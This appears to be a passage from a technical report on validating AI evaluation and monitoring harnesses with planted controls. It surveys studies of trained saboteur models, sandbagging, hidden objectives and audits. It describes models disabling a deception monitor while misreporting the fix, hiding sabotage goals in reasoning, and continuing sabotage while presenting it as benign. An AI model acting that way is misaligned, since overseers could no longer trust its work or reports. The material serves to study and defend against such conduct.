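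Anthropic has used prompted models to validate a tool that builds evaluations automatically, described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Someone describes a behavior in writing, and a language model invents scenarios that might bring it out. Another model plays the user and simulates the tools while the model under test responds. A judge then scores each episode from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of episodes that score 7 or more.

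The researchers chose ten quirks, including flattery, growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and slipping flaws into AI safety research. For each quirk, they ran 50 episodes with a model prompted to show it and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated this three times. They hid the prompt from the judge and from the model playing the user. The baseline was Claude Sonnet 4, or Claude Sonnet 3.7 where they already knew Sonnet 4 had the quirk.

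Bloom clearly separated the prompted model from the baseline for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the baseline model promoted itself about as often as the prompted model. Giving Bloom example transcripts of the quirk made little difference.

A failed control therefore doesn't always mean that the harness is broken. The two rates help to narrow down the cause:

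| Flag rate, known-bad model | Flag rate, baseline | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The control has passed | Nothing |
| Low | Low | The model didn't misbehave, or the harness lost the evidence | Check the model's actions outside the harness |
| High | High | The baseline has the behavior too, or the judge flags everything | Read the baseline's transcripts |
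| Low | High | Someone swapped the labels or reversed the scale | Trace one episode by hand |

The harness was right to flag self-promotion in the baseline model, which was wrongly assumed to be clean. A team that blamed the judge might have adjusted it until it stopped flagging the baseline, and so missed a real behavior in an ordinary model. Running a third model with instructions not to promote itself could help avoid this mistake. If its rate is much lower than the baseline's, the harness can measure the behavior.

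The nine successes are a little less impressive than they look, because Gupta and colleagues used the same description of each quirk to prompt the model and to build the evaluation. Bloom therefore tested for exactly what the model had been told to do. Such a test can't reveal that a definition is too narrow, for example that a definition of sabotage leaves out raised thresholds.

Another experiment shows the advantage of running a whole model. Four models took turns playing the user and the tools in the same scenarios for three of the quirks. With GPT-5 in that role, the increasingly enthusiastic model scored only about 1 point above its baseline on average, compared with about 6 points with the others, even though the known-bad model and the judge stayed the same. Planted transcripts would not have exposed this problem, because they skip the conversation in which the behavior failed to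 appear.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lightweight version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model would catch one that was sabotaging its work. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents, and it cites its pre-release audits as evidence that the models aren't sabotaging these tasks.

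They prepared five models, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model | Extra training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 Internal | Knowledge of Anthropic's internal work | Benign |
| Claude Constitution | The same, plus documents derived from Anthropic's written principles for Claude | Benign |
| CC + Q&A Sabotage | Internal knowledge, plus subtle sabotage of coding tasks and answers to questions | Saboteur |
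| Synth docs + CC Sabotage | Internal knowledge, plus subtle sabotage of coding tasks and invented documents that give Claude a motive | Saboteur |
| CC Egregious Sabotage | Internal knowledge, plus coding sabotage meant to do as much damage as possible | Saboteur |

To make the saboteurs, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 Internal real requests from Anthropic's own staff and a prompt telling it to sabotage the company's work. The prompt had a "subtle" version and an "egregious" version. The model planned its sabotage in a private scratchpad before replying. The researchers then deleted the prompt and the plan and trained new models on what was left. In one training example, the model deletes a folder of test data while claiming to fix a file's formatting. The "subtle" prompt also produced some blatant sabotage, though much less than the "egregious" one.

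A separate check used tasks the researchers had kept out of training. One grader, told to look for any suspicious flaw, found some in every model, including the benign ones. Another, told to look for unmistakable sabotage, found some in all three saboteurs and none in the benign models. Both graders were Sonnet 4.5 Internal, a close relative of the models being checked. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, so an audit had to recreate the right setting to catch them.

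The audit began with an automated tool called Petri, which uses one model to invent situations and try them on another. Petri ran on all five models with the same settings as in a real audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions (short descriptions of a situation to try). Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

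He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97% and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". He gave the benign models less than a 50% chance of being saboteurs, although they also showed some warning signs. Guessing at random for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

Most of the evidence came from coding tasks. One transcript closely resembles the invented monitoring example. The model had to repair a service that checked other models' output for signs of deception and kept crashing because it lacked memory. It made the functions that load the search patterns return empty lists, then reported that it had simplified the detector and that the service should now restart. Another transcript would have passed a scorer that looked only at actions, because the model correctly refused to release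 an AI system without authorization. But its reasoning described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and included the idea that good behavior might earn it more freedom later.

The automated tool did much worse without Bowman. Its summary report and average scores exposed only the egregious saboteur. The summary didn't identify the other two as saboteurs, and their average scores were no higher than those of the benign models.

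### How averages hid correct flags

According to Treutlein and colleagues, the judge almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts. But all five models, including the benign ones, also showed a lot of erratic misbehavior, and the few transcripts with clear sabotage hardly affected scores averaged over thousands. The overall summary, which a model wrote from the individual summaries, also left out those transcripts.

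An invented example shows how small the effect on an average can be. Suppose an audit of one model produces 2,100 transcripts. Twenty contain clear sabotage and score 9, and the other 2,080 score 2.0 on average. The mean is

(20 × 9 + 2,080 × 2.0) / 2,100 = 2.07.

A benign model has a mean score of 2.00 over the same number of transcripts. Suppose also that 15 of each model's transcripts score a 7 or an 8 for odd but harmless behavior.

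| Measure | Benign model | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Transcripts scoring 7 or more | 15 | 35 |
| Acts of sabotage among the 20 highest-scoring transcripts | 0 | 20 |

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, two identical models would differ by 0.07 or more in about 15% of comparisons, so the difference in means provides almost no evidence. A gap as large as 35 against 15 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Reading the 20 highest-scoring transcripts is better still, because the reader finds 20 acts of sabotage and needs no statistical test.

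Running more episodes wouldn't increase the difference in means, which equals the share of transcripts with sabotage multiplied by how much higher they score than the rest, or (20/2,100) × (9 − 2) ≈ 0.07. A larger sample could show that the difference is real, but most readers would still consider 0.07 points on a ten-point scale trivial.

Counts and reviews can fail too. If the judge gives the sabotage a 6 instead of a 9, both models have 15 transcripts above the threshold. And if 300 harmless transcripts also score 9, someone who reads 20 of the top 320 at random can expect to find only one or two acts of sabotage. Sorting by more than one score helps. Bowman found many of the incriminating transcripts by looking at those with high scores for bizarre behavior, not just for sabotage.

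Testers can check the summary step separately by mixing 20 transcripts of known sabotage into 2,080 from a benign model and seeing whether the summary mentions the sabotage. Whatever the result, it is sensible to have ordinary code attach the highest-scoring transcripts to every report, so readers get them even if the summary omits them.

Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated audit would have caught all three saboteurs if the two benign models in the test had behaved as well as the public version of Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models also scored worse than the public version, so using it as the baseline would have cast suspicion on all five models.

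### Overt and subtle sabotage

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their work is that their saboteurs were overt. Nobody had trained them to evade an audit, and all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. A model that only worked slightly below its ability would be much harder to catch. Auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which the automated tool did not do effectively.

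Some of the other limits also made the audit easier. The saboteurs misbehaved in some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave more chances to catch them. The tool could also write the beginning of a model's reply or read its scratchpad, which sometimes drew out an admission. These tricks may work only on models trained in this way, though Bowman also found sabotage in the actions of every saboteur. The benign models' erratic behavior made the audit harder and could have changed the result if the sabotage had been less obvious. A model that recognized the audit as a test might also have behaved well throughout.

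More recent evidence suggests that subtlety matters a great deal. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert carry out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeat them with the aim of reaching a wrong conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. In one sabotaged experiment, the expert skipped a technique that would have made a hidden behavior easier to install in a model, then reported that the behavior couldn't be installed.

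Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of these records. They had 90 minutes for each audit, help from AI models and permission to run their own experiments. They gave a randomly chosen sabotaged record a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They fully identified only 17% of the individual acts of sabotage they encountered. Claude Fable 5.1, which couldn't run experiments, ranked the sabotaged record higher 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the acts, although its lead over the human auditors was not statistically certain.

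Auditors who found one act of sabotage didn't always find the rest. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none noticed the other two major faults. All the sabotage came from one person who already knew the honest result, so a model might be better or worse at it. Still, catching an overt saboteur doesn't show that a team's audit would catch a careful one.

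### Named and unnamed behaviors

Treutlein et al. and Taylor et al. both modeled their blind tests on the hidden-objective game of Marks et al., which Anthropic described in March 2025. The game's organizers invented 52 errors that automated graders might make during training, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that graders really make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well, which was the separate check that it had learned to pursue high marks in general, not just 47 odd habits.

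After a period of open-ended work, the organizers showed the four teams one of the odd behaviors and asked them to find its cause and other behaviors with the same cause. The three successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the graders' errors. One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The fourth team had only API access, so it could send the model messages but not examine its training data, and it did not find the objective.

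Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real misaligned model may not come with a few documents that explain its misalignment. But most evaluation harnesses are in a similar position to the fourth team, because they record only what a model writes and does. They may count the chocolate omelettes without revealing why the model makes them.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports results for both measuring a named behavior and finding an unnamed one. When researchers named the behavior, an AI agent built an evaluation that separated models with and without it in 88% of runs. When they didn't, an agent searching for anything concerning found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them. On the hidden-objective game, a single agent succeeded 13% of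 the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

These figures measure different things on different models, so they can't be compared exactly. They do suggest that a behavior is easier to detect when it is named in advance, partly because the evaluator knows which situations to create. An open-ended investigator may never see a behavior that appears only in certain contexts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also report this problem in *AuditBench*.

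The claim in the final report should determine which control to use. If the monitoring team claims only that a model did not weaken alarms, a known-bad model that weakens alarms is a suitable control. If the team claims that it found no dangerous behavior of any kind, it needs known-bad models whose behavior the people building the evaluation don't know. One of these might copy customers' passwords into a log file without touching any alarms. A judge that scores only alarm sabotage would probably give it a 1.

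### Hidden abilities

In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score from a capable model is the equivalent of a false zero. Taylor and colleagues used their password-locked models to test whether investigators could recognize such a score. The game had two sandbagging models and three benign ones. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its "password" was the indentation of the list of available tools. Oak performed badly with the usual four spaces and well with two.

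Two of the benign models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The third was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked as if it should be more capable than it was. These models were included so that investigators who suspected everything would get some cases wrong.

The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. For another 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. Training exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct answer, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. They ran out of time to try this training on the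 hacking exercises, where later analysis showed that it would have exposed Oak.

The same method sometimes raised the scores of benign models, so a rise after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less if the goal is only to find out what a model can do, because the higher score is the useful one either way.

A password-locked model is also a convenient control for an ability test. The testers first run it with the password. If it scores badly, the harness is understating what models can do. They then run it without the password, using the extra prompting or training they normally use to bring out a model's full ability. If the score stays low, those methods would probably miss a real sandbagger too. If the score recovers, that is encouraging but weaker evidence that the methods would catch one. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier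 to unlock than one that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

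## Keeping the controls independent of whoever wrote the harness

Controls tend to share the harness's blind spots when the same model or team writes both. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in ordinary programming in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs written by five language models and asked the models for tests. When a model wrote tests in the session that had produced the faulty code, they caught about 14% of the faults. When it worked from the task description alone in a new session, they caught 25%. Giving a model both the description and the code helped very little, because it then relied mostly on the code. Even the tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had selected faults that were fairly hard to detect.

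An author who can run the controls may build a harness that passes them but doesn't work in general. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a table component for web pages as a library that other programs could use. A set of 222 tests checked the table's behavior through a demonstration page. Agents without access to the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In 11 other runs, the agents used the tests while they worked, and every result passed at least 221. But in seven of these runs, the demonstration page had its own copy of some of the behavior, and the library's version was unused or missing. In one case, disabling the library's column-resizing code changed none of the 29 resizing test results.

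The agents saw only the tests' names and whether they passed, not their code, and Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating. A model could get a similar result without any bad intent by repeatedly correcting a harness until 40 known controls pass. If it wanted to hide evidence, it would have the same opportunity and more reason to use it.

### Corrupted records in EnvOS

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluation pipeline with cases from several authors. EnvOS tests agents in software that changes during a task. For example, a clinic appointment may move to another location after the agent has looked it up. EnvOS archives each episode, and the pipeline then decides whether the test ran properly and whether the agent succeeded. Claude agents built the pipeline, and models from other companies designed three sets of corrupted records to test it. Each set also included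 good records that the pipeline should accept.

| Who designed the cases | Who made the records | Corrupted records | Caught | No verdict | Accepted as clean | Good records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-6 agent that could read all the code | The same agent | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 of 10 |
| A GPT-6 chat that saw only the rules and file formats | The EnvOS team | 26 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
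| A Gemini agent that saw the rules, file formats and sample records | The same agent | 39 | 25 | 2 | 12 | 3 of 16 |

The four accepted records in the first row passed under at least one of two readings of the rules. All four missing verdicts in the other rows occurred because deleted files crashed the evaluator. On the Gemini agent's set, simple log-checking scripts caught only 4 of 39, so the pipeline did much better than they did.

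Most of the 12 corruptions that the pipeline accepted changed one copy of a fact but not the others. Six altered only a derived value, such as a stored verdict, which the pipeline recalculates or never reads. Its conclusion about the episode was arguably still right in those cases, but it gave no warning that the record contradicted itself. Two others exposed undisputed gaps in the pipeline, which didn't compare the altered copy with the rest of the archive. The remaining four were poor tests. One record was identical to the original, one contained a field that the format doesn't have, and two gave a reason for stopping that the rules don't list.

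The monitoring harness could have the same weakness if it saved each score in both the transcript file and a results table. Changing a 9 to a 1 only in the table would remove a flag from the report, and comparing the two copies would reveal the change.

The gap between 0 of 26 and 12 of 39 doesn't measure the effect of authorship, because different models designed the two sets from different sample episodes. When the EnvOS team made the records for the GPT-6 chat's cases, they changed every copy of a fact consistently, but the Gemini agent often didn't. The team also left out 20 of the chat's 56 cases because no suitable episode existed or the result didn't match the specification, but they kept every case that the Gemini agent's program could generate.

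Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's 56 expected answers, including those for 10 of the 12 accepted corruptions. On the undisputed cases, the pipeline accepted 2 of 29, not clearly different from 0 of 26. This is the favorable reading, because they wrote their objections after seeing the scores. They rightly kept 25 of 39 as the main result.

A harness needs controls from outside authors, who can find gaps the team has overlooked, and from people who know the code, who can target its weak points. The results don't suggest that controls are better the less their author knows. The agent that could read all the code found four weaknesses with 18 corruptions. When the EnvOS team later made 15 corruptions of kinds they already knew about, the pipeline accepted 7.

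### Evidence on deliberate sabotage

How much effort to put into guarding against a dishonest harness author depends partly on whether models sabotage this kind of work. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* extends the work of Souly and colleagues to 297 scenarios and four Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In each scenario, the model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the model's continued operation. The earlier round by Souly and colleagues included tasks similar to building a harness, such as summarizing experiments and choosing monitors for live traffic.

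AISI found no case in which a model started sabotaging research on its own. As in the earlier round, human reviewers attributed the language-model graders' flags to errors.

In a second test, AISI gave the tested model a sabotage attempt to continue. Another model had generated the history, whose reasoning and actions showed an intent to sabotage the work, and AISI cut it off at various points. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, even though its reasoning showed otherwise. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 5% to 8% of cases. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

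When asked, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better because they recognized a test. The scenarios also cover only some kinds of research, and it is unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage work only when it is very confident of not being caught. A clean result on research sabotage is also weak evidence about other misbehavior. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a hacking evaluation in July 2026.

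Spontaneous sabotage of a harness therefore looks less likely at present than the other two causes of a false zero, honest error and shared blind spots. The 7% figure matters most when a model takes over a half-finished harness from another model. It makes sense to prefer safeguards that also catch honest mistakes, and most of those below do.

### Separate authorship

The easiest way to keep the controls independent of the model that wrote the harness is to write them in a new session. A second model writes the controls from a description of what the evaluation should detect, without seeing the harness code or the first model's reasoning. Sion and April (2026) tried this on three programs with 46 planted faults in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. Tests written by a model in a fresh session caught more of the faults than tests written by the model that had built the program. The model in the fresh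 session also found ambiguities in the specification. Using a model from another company didn't increase the number of faults caught.

Other evidence on using a model from a different company is mixed. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) asked models to write tests for mutants that an earlier set of tests had missed. A model from a different company than the original author killed 18 percentage points more of these mutants than a model from the same company. But much of the difference came from a single run, and technical failures in one of the two setups also contributed.

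*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used tests written by four models to screen AI-written program repairs. On the 21 tasks for which every model had produced usable tests, a model's tests let through on average 16% of its own wrong repairs and 19% of the other models'. The strongest model's tests were generally the best. The comparison was small and the researchers added it afterwards, but it suggests that the ability of the model writing the tests matters more than which company made that model.

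Using another company's model to write the controls may not make them independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. People should therefore write some of the controls, and others can come from real incidents.

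Sion and April recommend that someone other than the builder write tests in two rounds. The test writer first works without seeing the code and freezes those tests, then reads the code and adds more. Sion and April also advise that the builder's software should not be able to start, configure or stop the checks, and that nobody should reward the test writer for a passing result.

Having a second author write the controls mainly addresses shared blind spots. It does little against a dishonest harness author who can read the controls. The main drawback is that the new controls need checking, because the second author can misunderstand the task too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) evaluated test suites that four models had written from specifications alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted a correct program. If the controls' expected answers were wrong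 as often as these suites were, they would cause many false alarms about the harness.

### Held-out controls

A harness author needs some controls for debugging, but the team can hold back the rest. With 60 controls, the author might get 20 while a second person keeps the other 40 until the harness is finished. If the harness passes all 20 known controls but only 28 of the 40 held-out ones, the author has probably fitted it to the known ones.

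*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for coding tests, SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers and verdicts in a component separate from the tested agent and reports results only to the people running the evaluation. A team could apply the same separation to a model that writes harness code. It should also limit the feedback that model receives, since test names and pass or fail results were enough for the agents in Ma and colleagues' study to tailor their work to the tests.

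Held-out controls are easy to expose by accident. Someone or some agent read the file containing an earlier set of 10 held-out cases for EnvOS before the run, and the test code already contained a note explaining away one of the results. Kadu and colleagues ignored the note and don't present the set as blind. In another case, an AI agent searched the whole repository and printed lines from the scripts of a sealed set, though not the expected answers. The keeper should store held-out controls where the harness author can't search.

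Withholding controls from the harness author addresses both unintentional overfitting and deliberate attempts to pass only the known cases. But it gives the author less material for debugging, and it slows diagnosis because whoever keeps the controls can't just show the author what failed.

### Using the same path as ordinary runs

A harness can accidentally treat planted controls differently from real episodes. If the team loads controls from a separate folder with a separate script, a fault in the ordinary loading code will affect only the real episodes. A dishonest author who wanted to treat controls differently would need some way to tell the two apart. Controls should therefore go through the same code as real episodes, have the same kinds of names and settings, and be mixed in at random.

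For the monitoring service, the keeper could mix 20 planted episodes with the 500 ordinary ones. Suppose the report flags 18 of the 520, and the keeper's private list shows that all 18 were planted. The harness then caught 18 of the 20 planted episodes and flagged none of the ordinary ones.

This helps with honest errors and deliberate under-reporting, but not with a blind spot that the planted cases share. It adds only about 4% to the computation here, but reviewers spend time on incidents that never happened. The keeper also has to remove the planted episodes before anyone publishes the result, or the report will wrongly count 18 episodes as sabotaged by the model.

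### Committing to the expected answers

After a control fails, people may be tempted to change the expected answer by deciding that the case wasn't really sabotage. A cryptographic commitment prevents anyone from making such a change unnoticed. The commitment uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest.

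1. The keeper writes a file E with the expected verdict for every control, and generates a long random string r.
2. The keeper calculates the digest c = SHA-256(r ‖ E), where ‖ means joining the two together, and sends c to someone outside the team.
3. The team runs the controls and records the results.
4. The keeper reveals r and E, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that it gives c.

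The random string keeps others from guessing the answers. With ten controls and two possible verdicts for each, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answer lists. Without the string, if the rest of the file is predictable, a computer could hash all of them in an instant and find the one that matches.

A commitment guards against later changes to the answers, whether dishonest or wishful, and takes a few minutes. It doesn't show that the answers are correct or that they stayed secret. The EnvOS team had also sealed its 10 held-out cases with a digest, which proved only that nobody had changed them. Mistakes in the answers also still affect the official score, although a team can report its objections beside it, as Kadu and colleagues did.

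A digest can't restore a lost file, so whoever keeps the digest also has to save a copy of the file. Kadu and colleagues still have the digest of one of their earlier lists of frozen files, but no longer have the list. Chen and colleagues began storing exact copies after they had to reconstruct the design document of an earlier study.

### Retiring controls that the author has seen

A held-out control no longer tests how the harness handles an unfamiliar case once the harness author has seen the control or its answer. The team should then move it to the regression tests, where it can still show whether an old fault has returned. EnvOS keeps the 11 defects found during its development as regression cases. For seven of them, the faulty code had already produced a verdict on a model's episode.

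After learning which corruptions their pipeline missed, Kadu and colleagues wrote another checker, which caught all 15 corruptions in their later set. They conclude only that the new checker performs the checks they put into it.

Retiring controls addresses the same overfitting and deliberate gaming as holding them back, but it requires a steady supply of new ones. If the team discloses 10 of its 40 held-out controls at each release, they will last four releases.

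### Rerunning after a change

A passed control applies only to the harness, judge and tested model that took part in it.

| What changed | What to rerun | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The harness code | All the controls, with saved judge replies wherever the judge's input is the same | Computing time, and some new judge calls |
| The judge, its instructions or the software that serves it | Every planted transcript and its clean parent, several times | Judge calls |
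| The tested model | A scripted bad act, the checks for lost text, and a known-bad version of the new model | New episodes, and perhaps new training |

Teams may overlook the last row because the harness hasn't changed. Otterson's first analysis showed an enormous difference between models from two companies, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵. Almost all of the difference came from an output limit that silently cut off the wordier model's replies. Controls run with the other model could have passed despite the fault. After Otterson corrected the harness, replies were still cut off on three occasions, but the harness detected them.

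Software can enforce the reruns. The team saves digests of the code and the judge's instructions with the control results, and the harness won't start if the current files don't match. EnvOS does this for 29 files and folders and several other components. The check once halted a set of runs for about nine hours because someone had edited the program that generates the paper, and that program contained a sealed rule for interpreting results. The lost time probably contributed to the team completing only 21 of the 51 planned episodes by the deadline.

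Rerunning the controls can catch accidental errors introduced by later changes, and it makes it harder for a model to alter the harness after the harness has passed. A provider can change the model behind an unchanged name without affecting the digests of local files, so the team should also rerun a small set of controls on a schedule, perhaps weekly.

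## Whether planted failures resemble real ones

Every control relies on the assumption that a harness which catches planted failures will also catch natural ones. A team can't check this directly for the failures that matter most, because it doesn't know about them. Software researchers can check it more directly, because programmers keep records of the bugs they have fixed, and researchers can test whether mutants would have led to the discovery of those bugs. There are far fewer such records for misbehaving AI models, so most of the evidence about them comes from comparing one kind of planted model with another.

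### Mutants and real bugs

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 bugs that programmers had fixed in five Java programs. They isolated each fix to get a faulty and a correct version of the program that differed only by that fix. For each bug, they also had the programmers' own tests, including at least one that exposed it. If mutants resemble real bugs, the tests should detect at least one more mutant when the exposing test is added.

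For 73% of the bugs, the test that exposed the bug also killed an additional mutant, so the coupling effect often holds for real bugs. But some of these tests killed more mutants simply because they ran more of the program. When the exposing test ran no new lines, it killed an additional mutant in only 59% of cases. The 59% figure is probably the better guide for a harness, because even a few controls run most of its code.

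The other 95 bugs show what mutation tends to miss. Better rules for making mutants could have covered 32 of them, but Just and colleagues saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of these, programmers had to change or replace a faulty algorithm. In another seven, they fixed the bug by deleting code. A mutation tool makes a small change to the correct program, so it can't recreate any of these seven bugs without writing the unwanted code itself.

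In the monitoring harness, such a bug might be a line that skips any transcript without a final reply, added because those transcripts used to crash the report. The results would then omit an episode in which the model disabled an alarm and ran out of time. Swapping operators and deleting lines would never produce this fault, so a person or a language model has to write it.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically and compared those that caught a bug with those that missed it. For 182 of 194 bugs, the sets that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even counting only mutants in code that both sets ran.

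### The effect of having more tests

A large set of tests tends to kill more mutants and catch more real bugs than a small one, simply because it contains more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, therefore compared sets of the same size. They drew thousands of random test sets for each bug, using 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from C programs. The correlation between mutation score and catching the bug (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the sets varied in size, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when they were all the same size.

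Very high mutation scores were still useful. The 10% of test sets with the highest scores caught bugs more often than random sets of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. These averages slightly overstate the improvement because they leave out the 102 bugs for which it was not statistically significant.

The correlation is weak partly because most mutants are unrelated to any particular bug. Papadakis and colleagues compared the tests that failed on each mutant with those that failed on the real bug. Half of the bugs had at least one mutant that matched them almost perfectly, but only about 1% of all mutants were even moderately similar to the real bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* describes a similar pattern in 32,002 mutants and 144 real bugs. About 10% of the mutants were strongly linked to a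 real bug, and about half of the bugs had at least one such mutant.

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Just and three others from the 2014 study, reject the idea that test set size distorts the comparison. They argue that researchers shouldn't hold size fixed, because size and mutation score naturally rise together. Small sets with high scores hardly exist in practice, so comparing random sets of equal size reveals little about the tests people write. In their own data, sets built to reach a given mutation score caught more bugs than sets built to run the same share of the code, but they were also much larger, which makes the question hard to settle.

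This dispute matters less for a harness than it might seem, because neither group doubts that surviving mutants help a team decide which control to add next. But a mutation score of 90% doesn't mean that the controls would catch 90% of real faults. Comparing scores also requires care when one set has more controls than the other. Suppose a team's 12 old controls score 0.60 and its 60 new ones score 0.80. To find out whether the new controls are better chosen or just more numerous, the team can repeatedly draw 12 of the new ones at random and average the scores of these samples. If that average is also about 0.60, the improvement came from having more controls.

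### Mutants written by language models

Language models seem to write more realistic mutants than fixed rules do. *On the Use of Large Language Models in Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 851 real Java bugs. The researchers asked six models for small faults where each real bug had been, and counted the bug as detected if the tests that killed those mutants would also have exposed it. The table compares GPT-4o with Major, the best of the rule-based tools.

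| Measure | GPT-4o | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs detected | 93.4% | 74.4% |
| Real bugs detected, newer bugs only | 84.6% | 56.1% |
| Mutants that fail at least one test that the real bug fails | 43.6% | 36.0% |
| Mutants that compile | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| Mutants that are duplicates or unchanged code | 7.8% | 0% |

The second row covers 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The model may have seen some of the older bugs during training, so the newer ones are the fairer test, and GPT-4o's lead was larger on them. The other rows show the drawbacks of using a language model, such as the quarter of its mutants that didn't compile. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

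More than half of GPT-4o's mutants still had no failing test in common with the bug they were supposed to resemble. GPT-4o detected most bugs because it wrote many different mutants for each, so a harness team should ask for a large batch rather than rely on a few that look realistic. Wang and colleagues told the models where each bug had been. A team testing its own harness doesn't know where its bugs are, so it has to spread its mutants across the code.

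In all of these studies, the "real" bugs are ones that somebody noticed, fixed and could reproduce with a test. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept 357. This limit is particularly serious for harnesses, because faults that hide evidence are easy to miss and so are probably scarce in the archives.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

For AI models, researchers can at least check whether the results depend on how they planted the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The researchers used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which gives four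 versions per behavior.

To plant a behavior through examples, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it through documents, they used 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which the model had supposedly shown the behavior. Models trained on documents confessed to the behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations.

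The milder training against confession used answers that another model had edited to remove any admission. The stronger version also showed the model its original admissions as examples of what not to say, which brought confessions down to 1% or 2%.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model without knowing what was hidden. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. In that tool, a second model writes up to 100 text openings, and the model under investigation continues each one as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

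Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and 82.6% with the stronger. Each of the four training combinations has 14 models, so the average for the two conversation-trained groups must be

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%.

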